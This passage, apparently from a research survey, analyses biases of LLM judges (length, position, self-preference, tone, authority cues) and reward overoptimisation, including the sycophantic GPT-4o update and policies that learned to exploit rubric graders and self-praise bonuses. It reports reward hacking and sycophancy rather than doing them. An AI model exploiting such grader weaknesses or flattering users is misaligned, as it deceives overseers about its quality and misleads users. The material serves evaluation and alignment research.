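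A mistake in the calculation could explain the odd figures. The study showed each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge prefers the same long answer both times, its verdict changes from "first" to "second", so the length difference (first minus second) must also change sign. If it doesn't, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is near zero for any consistent judge. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but the figures are too odd to support the claim that length bias has almost disappeared.

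### What the edit tests add

The 36.6% for GPT-4o is also hard to interpret. According to an ICML 2026 abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the same work, *Auditing the Judge* measures the strength of a bias on cases where the judge and people originally agreed, so any change of verdict, even a random one, counts as a departure from the human choice. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing else has changed. The figure therefore needs a baseline, such as the share of verdicts that change when someone rewords an answer but keeps its length and format. Rewriting an answer to a new length can also add or remove useful content, in which case the judge may be right to change its verdict.

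Soumik measured whether judges preferred longer or shorter responses, which a reversal rate also doesn't show. The judges compared pairs of shorter and expanded responses, with 0 as neutral and positive scores for a preference for the longer one. The three judges from Meta and Google clearly favoured longer responses, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred conciseness, at −0.12, and GPT-4o scored −0.04.

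| Study | Comparison | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Responses as the chatbots wrote them | Correlation of 0.003 with length |
| Soumik | Shorter and expanded responses | Preference of −0.04, close to neutral |
| *Auditing the Judge* | The same pair before and after a change in length | 36.6% of verdicts changed |

The last two rows can both be true. If lengthening an answer changed 16 of 100 verdicts in its favour and 20 against it, 36% of verdicts would change, but the net preference would be only −0.04. GPT-4o would then be sensitive to length without consistently favouring long answers. This would make its individual verdicts less reliable, but would distort a ranking of chatbots much less than a consistent bias would.

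Padding that adds no information tests length bias more cleanly than rewriting does. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler text to responses and measured how strongly it affected eight judges. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. All these results most likely mean that length bias has shrunk in good judges and varies in direction, but hasn't fallen to the level Norman and colleagues report.

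The evidence on formatting is more consistent. Soumik found style bias in all five judges, with values from 0.10 to 0.76, and most of it favoured Markdown over plain prose. It was much larger than their bias towards whichever response came first. GPT-4o was neutral on length in Soumik's test, but in the Microsoft and Yonsei study lists reversed more of its verdicts than any other feature did. A developer who corrects only for length could therefore leave a larger formatting bias in place.

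Researchers can also use edit tests to correct for bias. The Microsoft and Yonsei researchers estimated each feature's effect from their edits and subtracted it from the judge's preference, without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the verdict changes caused by bias. *VoirDire* uses edits to find which differences between judges' scores reflect surface features, then reduces their influence when it combines the scores. It improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over other ways of combining judges. If the judge is an open model, researchers can also change its internal activity directly. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies patterns in this activity that carry length bias and switches them off, but warns that the same technique could also strengthen the bias.

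## Order, authorship and other irrelevant cues that change a verdict

A judge's verdict can change with the order in which it reads two answers, the identity of an answer's author, a note about what other people thought of the answer, or the direction of the rating scale. These cues are irrelevant to judging quality, unlike extra length, which sometimes makes an answer better.

### Position bias

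Position bias can be measured with two numbers. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different winner when the answers swap places. The lean is the gap between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first, counted over both orders.

The table shows invented verdicts on five pairs of answers, X and Y. The judge saw each pair twice in each order.

| Pair | Two runs with X first | Two runs with Y first | What the judge does |
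|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, X | X, X | Prefers X |
| 2 | Y, Y | Y, Y | Prefers Y |
| 3 | X, X | Y, Y | Picks the first answer |
| 4 | X, X | Y, Y | Picks the first answer |
| 5 | Y, Y | X, X | Picks the second answer |

This judge always gives the same verdict when the answers are shown in the same order, but swapping them changes the winner in three of the five pairs, a flip rate of 60%. The first answer wins 12 of the 20 verdicts, or 60%, so the lean is 0.10. The lean is much smaller than the flip rate because the judge favors the second answer in pair 5, which cancels out one of the two pairs where it favors the first.

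Norman and colleagues measured the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the highest in the study. A developer who switches from Pro to Flash to save money could get a far more biased judge. The table also gives flip rates for five of the judges.

| Judge | Lean on MT-Bench | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
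|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after the two answers were swapped almost as often as Qwen did, but its changes favoured both positions about equally. Some of these changes would have happened without a swap, because MiniMax was also less consistent than the other judges when it judged the same answers again in the same order. Qwen was the most consistent judge in the study on these repeats, so nearly all of its changes came from the order.

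Position affects a verdict more when the judge can't identify the right answer. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose questions are harder. However, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

The published leans don't quite fit their definition. A pair whose winner stays the same when the order is swapped gives each position one win, so if the judge always names a winner, the lean can't exceed half the flip rate. The published lean exceeds that limit for nine of the 17 judges with both figures, including Qwen. Most likely, Norman and colleagues reported the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice the lean. Qwen would then have picked its favoured position about 60% of the time instead of 69%, and the ranking of the judges would stay the same. Counting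 ties as losses for both positions could also have inflated the figures.

### What swapping the order repairs

Judging every pair in both orders cancels the lean, because each chatbot's answer comes first equally often.

Swapping the order of the answers can show that position decided a verdict, but not which answer is better. If verdicts that reverse count as ties, Qwen 3 8B would leave 37% of JudgeBench's pairs undecided, although each pair has a correct answer. Swapping also doesn't correct a bias toward features of the answers themselves. A judge biased toward bullet points will choose the bulleted answer in both orders, and this consistency makes the verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

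The method also requires many more judgments when there are more than two answers, because four answers have 24 possible orders. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) cites results from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye et al., 2024). When two answers swapped places, GPT-4o kept its verdict 77.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 83.2%. With three or four answers, the figure fell below 50%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a judge that guesses is less likely to pick the same answer twice when there are more to choose from.

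### When favouring one's own answers is a bias

A judge that often prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better. If people prefer a model's answers to a rival's 70% of the time, and the model itself, acting as judge, prefers them 75% of the time, its self-preference is the 5-point difference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to choose it when they judge. But a judge may often choose its own answers because of bias or because they are better. To separate the two, some later researchers compare the judge's verdicts with those of people or another trusted standard. Others use only pairs of equal quality, in which an unbiased judge should choose its own answer about half the time.

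Yang, Hu and colleagues took the second approach in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing one of its own answers, in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

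| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. If a model's verdicts depend on order as often for its own answers as for others', LongCat would give itself a win rate of about 81% against equally good opponents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give itself about 27%.

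Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, as they intended. By definition, each of the two answers takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs in which order made no difference. A model that scores long answers higher and also writes them would therefore appear to favour itself even if it didn't identify its own answers. This distorts a leaderboard as much as self-recognition would, but hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent it.

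The results also depend on whether the answers were equally good. The two graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. On a deliberately difficult sample, the classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched the majority view of three human experts 79.8% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini rate Claude's answers more highly than people do, Claude would appear biased against its own answers when it was right to prefer the other one.

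### Whether stronger models favour themselves less

Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. They also tested each model as a judge on 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time, but six of these still favoured themselves by more than 8 points. Another four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral.

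Among the other seven, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking did surprisingly badly. They were right on only 55% and 51% of these easy pairs, respectively, which is close to guessing. Both are capable models that normally reason before they answer, but the prompt asked for a single letter, which may have caused the failures. The study therefore provides little evidence about self-preference in reasoning models, and its models all date from before 2026.

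One remedy for self-preference is to have the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

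### Preference leakage

A judge's preference for its own style can distort a benchmark even when its own answers are left out, because one of the other chatbots may have learned from the judge. Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write 50,000 answers, trains a small chatbot on them, and then uses GPT-4o to compare that chatbot with its rivals. The chatbot has learned GPT-4o's phrasing and way of organising an answer, so any preference GPT-4o has for its own style benefits the chatbot. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and described it as a form of contamination.

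Even a modest preference for a judge's own style can change a ranking. If the judge chooses answers in its own style in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a chatbot trained to write in that style will appear to have a 70-point lead on Arena's scale. By comparison, the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Arena's sample ranking was 18 points.

Preference leakage is hard to detect because the judge and the chatbot trained on its answers have different names and may come from different companies, and developers don't always publish the sources of their training data. A chatbot trained on a good model's answers may also be better than its rivals. Evaluators can check for leakage by repeating the comparison with judges from unrelated companies, or with people. If the chatbot does well only when its teacher is the judge, leakage is the likely reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method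 doesn't separate a judge's preference for itself from its preference for related models.

### Authority, majority opinion and tone

CALM covers twelve biases. For most of them, it makes one change to a comparison that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding a fake citation to the worse answer, and counts how often the judge's verdict stays the same.

Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of these tests in 2026 with two corrections. CALM always shows the better answer first, which makes a judge that favors the first position look accurate, so they showed it first in only half of the pairs. They also subtracted the share of verdicts that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 8%, the citation's effect is 4 percentage points.

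Tone had the strongest effect on typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several of these models also favored an answer that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model had supposedly written. Most cues mainly reversed verdicts in which the typed decision model had low confidence. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased than these models.

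Some of the effect of tone may be reasonable. In this test, both answers reach the correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. People might also prefer a calm explanation of a maths problem to an angry one.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much similar cues change scores on a 1-to-10 scale. They added a favourable or an unfavourable version of each cue to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The table shows the average change for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without any cue was 5.84. The favourable figures are averages of the published per-benchmark results.

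| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of most reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Cited authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Claim about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Name of the model that wrote it | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful had the largest effect, lowering scores by 1.0 to 2.5 points depending on the benchmark. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered scores, perhaps because praise attached to an answer looks out of place. Adding an academic citation made almost no difference on average. A statement that the author had carefully revised the answer was the only favourable cue that raised scores much.

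All seven judges in the study reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. On average, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by about 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers had invented the opinions in these cues, so they contained no information about the answers. If 87% of real readers had found an answer unhelpful, that would justify a lower score.

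Tone had almost no effect on Llama's scores but reversed many verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because the two studies measured the effect differently and used different judges and tones. An effect too small to move a score by a full point can still decide a comparison between two good answers.

### Reversing the rating scale

If a judge's instructions are changed from defining 5 as excellent and 1 as poor to defining 1 as excellent and 5 as poor, its scores should change but its verdicts should not. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges on five benchmarks. They subtracted each reversed-scale score from 6, so a 2 became a 4, and compared the result with the score on the ordinary scale.

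Judges sometimes change their scores even when the scale stays the same, so Kim and colleagues ran the ordinary scale twice and measured how much further agreement fell when they reversed it. The table shows the results on the summaries in SummEval.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Effect of reversal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
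| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma four times as much as GPT-5.4. The two look equally reliable if one considers only the reversed scores, but Gemma almost always repeats its score when nothing changes, so more of its inconsistency comes from the reversal. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the effect was larger than 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. Larger models didn't necessarily do better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more sensitive than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

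Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from the two scales, which takes one extra judgement per answer. Averaging reduces the influence of either scale's direction, and they found that it did not reduce agreement with people. Low numbers rarely mean high quality, so part of the effect may come from judges misreading the reversed scale. The test shows that numbers influence judges beyond their stated meaning, but it doesn't show how wrong the scores on an ordinary scale are.

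### Where the bias appears inside a judge

Each layer of a language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded these activations in three open models while the models judged the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In cases where the cue had changed the score substantially, they looked for the direction in which it had shifted the activations. Different cues shifted them in different directions, and these differences became clearer in later layers.

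The researchers then changed the activations directly. When they added the shift to an answer without a cue, the judge scored it as if the cue were there. When they subtracted the shift from an answer with a cue, the score returned almost to normal. Random shifts of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The shift for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching shift but still much more than a random one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

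Xu and colleagues also used the activations to predict which answers would lose at least one point because of an unfavourable cue. They tested this on three benchmarks not used to find the directions. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, the method ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text.

These experiments show that changing the activations is enough to create or remove the bias, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a judge may not normally produce the bias in exactly this way. The method requires access to a judge's internal activations, so developers can't use it on judges they can reach only through a company's interface.

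### Using a second model as an auditor

In Wang and colleagues' method, a second model reads the first model's reasoning and answer before giving the final verdict, whereas a judge panel combines separate verdicts. The second model's instructions don't mention bias.

To compare auditors from other companies, the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B as the first model. It answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Each question included a misleading cue, which was either a claim that most people or leading experts favoured a particular option, an irrelevant fact, or the user's own opinion. The table shows the share of correct answers, with 200 questions for each cue.

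| Who gave the final answer | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant fact | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

The best of the five auditors depended on the bias. GPT-4o was best at correcting for majority opinion and experts, while GLM-5 was best when the user had stated an opinion. GPT-4o was also best when the cue was an irrelevant fact, but no auditor improved on Qwen's own answers in that case.

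A model that resists bias on its own isn't necessarily a good auditor. Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% of the majority questions right alone but only 40% as an auditor. If it had copied Qwen's answers, it would have scored 83%. It may have overturned many correct answers, although a technical problem, such as answers the scoring program couldn't read, could also explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the auditor according to the bias. On questions they had not used to make that choice, this gave 88.4% correct answers, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o checked everything and 80.5% without an auditor. But the developer has to know which bias affects each question, which is rarely possible.

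Replacing the original judge may be simpler than adding an auditor. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% across the four cues, about the same as the best combination, without needing the type of bias specified. On a separate set of preference comparisons in which the user stated an opinion, GPT-4o was right 58.5% of the time alone and 53.0% as Qwen's auditor. An auditor therefore makes most sense when a developer can't replace the original judge, for example because of a contract or rules about where data may go.

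## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

Optimising a chatbot against a proxy tends to make it give more answers that the proxy misjudges. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. How much optimisation a proxy can withstand depends on the kind of errors it makes.

### Why selection also selects errors

Suppose a proxy's score equals a response's true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring of many responses is then usually better than average, but its score is also usually too high. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25. On average, quality then accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of that response's lead over the average score, and error accounts for the other 20%.

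| Responses sampled | Winner's average score | Its true quality | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

As the sample grows, the proxy overrates its top-scoring answer by more, but the answer it picks from 1,000 is still better than the one it picks from 16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the proxy's errors are well-behaved noise like this, true quality keeps rising with the score.

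True quality can fall if the proxy makes rare but very large errors, such as always giving the top score to answers with a particular flaw. It can also fall if the proxy relies on a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then makes the policy's answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the proxy still rewards it. Gao and colleagues expected this second kind of failure to cause most of the decline they measured.

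### How gold reward rises and then falls

Measuring the decline directly would take human judgements at many points during optimisation, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used the labels to train and validate smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

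The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Increasing a makes the gold reward rise faster, and increasing b makes it turn down sooner. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The original policy's average reward is 0, and the units are standard deviations of the gold reward.

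For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses this formula and invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). It is quite flat around the peak, so a developer who stops at 16 responses gets a gold reward only 0.03 below the maximum. A developer who samples 1,000 generates about 60 times as many responses and gets a worse answer. If a more accurate proxy halved b to 0.15, the peak would be twice as high and would come at about 180,000 responses.

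Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after seeing all the data.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point before the gold reward peaked, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

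Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought a more capable policy might exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two policy sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy. This warning matters more now because the chatbots of 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in these experiments.

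The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may have shared some errors, and optimising for a shared error would raise both scores. People might therefore have noticed a decline in quality before the gold model's score fell.

### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

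σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer with little data gains nothing from a larger KL budget.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the simplified model behind the formula, the data gives no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared. The best of N normally distributed values is at most about σ × √(2 ln N) above average. The KL limit works similarly, since a budget of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K responses.

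Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data soon brings small returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, which increases its square root by only 40%. Doubling the data from there increases the square root by less than 3%. By the same rule, doubling the data lets a developer raise the KL budget by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. The table shows how well four formulas explained these peaks for the smallest proxy size.

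| Peak gold reward grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the two larger proxy sizes, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) when the labels contained no noise. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the formula still explained about 95% of the variation.

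The derivation treats responses as unrelated, but real reward models generalise from one response to another, and the experiments tested them on new prompts. The good fit therefore supports the formula but does not confirm the derivation. The formula also limits how high quality can peak, but not how steeply it falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a chatbot. They only chose among or reweighted responses written by an existing model.

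### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how strongly training kept the policy close to the reference model.

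GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. When the limits on this movement were loose, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a best-of-n curve fitted them about as well.

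Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probabilities. The policy could give A and B 50% each, or give them 0.5% each and C the remaining 99%. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so training can shift probability to many responses that nobody has judged.

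IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and its largest model showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

The usual training statistics also did little to reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had almost no relationship with the win rate. A developer therefore needs a separate evaluation to decide when to stop training. This study used an LLM judge for that evaluation, so it doesn't show exactly where the win rate would have peaked with human judges.

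### Longer answers in Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models. In early experiments, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The version trained with the largest reward model scored best on Arena-Hard with style correction, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than that of the version trained with the smallest.

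With the 7B reward model, the chatbot's reward rose largely because its answers got longer. Its Arena-Hard score was also much higher without style correction than with it, which Wang, Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the gains came mainly from length. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

The 7B reward model also made training unstable. The table shows the best result with three setups, each including a small KL penalty.

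| Setup with the 7B reward model | Steps to best result | Arena-Hard | With style correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the loss over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Average within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Also limit extreme rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging within each answer first prevents long answers from counting more than short ones. The researchers limited extreme rewards by standardising the scores for each prompt and squeezing them into the range −1 to 1. For example, if four answers score 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 9, the last one's reward becomes 0.94.

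Limiting extreme rewards kept training stable for another 400 steps and raised the ordinary score by 2 points, but the style-corrected score fell by almost 1 point. The extra training therefore seems to have improved the answers' appearance more than their content. The drop could be noise, but both scores should have risen if the content had improved.

In a separate experiment with the 72B reward model and a newer chatbot, training worked about equally well without these measures or the KL penalty. All of this evidence comes from automatic benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the answers.

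### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

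OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

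The ratings came from real people, and even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have encouraged flattery. Users click thumbs-up when they like an answer at that moment, which is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial measured the same kind of approval that the update had been trained to win. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

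The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release on the basis of testers' concerns, even if the numbers look good. Its account is an early assessment with no experiment that removes the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much that signal contributed.

### Policies that exploit rubric graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested whether rubrics are harder to exploit than a general score because their criteria are specific. They trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to check its answers against the criteria.

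A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members marked as unmet.

| Subject and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
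|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement on medical questions was measured on responses from before training. By the end of training, most of the new points it awarded were for criteria that the whole panel marked as failed. On HealthBench, the chatbot trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

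Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, illustrated here with invented criteria for a question about chest pain:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, it told the user to call an ambulance but not to avoid driving, when the criterion required both.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied. Advice to seek urgent care might count as saying that this could be a heart attack.
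- In 29%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. A general description of chest pain might count as a warning that the pain can spread to the arm.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. But even with the stronger judge, the panel-type judges that used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot overall, while those without a rubric preferred the original. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

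A likely reason is that the rubrics in this study only awarded points for things a response should include. An extra claim could earn points if it matched a criterion, and there was no penalty if it was false. HealthBench's negative criteria address this problem only for mistakes that the rubric's author anticipated.

Language models judged all these comparisons. The panel members agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as people agree with one another, but people did not compare the chatbots' overall quality.

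*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested cause and effect more directly by adding a known bias to the reward. Each response received its ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. Its total reward then kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell.

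Training without a bonus for self-praise raised the chatbot's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. But another self-praising chatbot, trained to follow instructions, scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the version trained without the bonus. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge had some of the same biases that the chatbot had learned to exploit.

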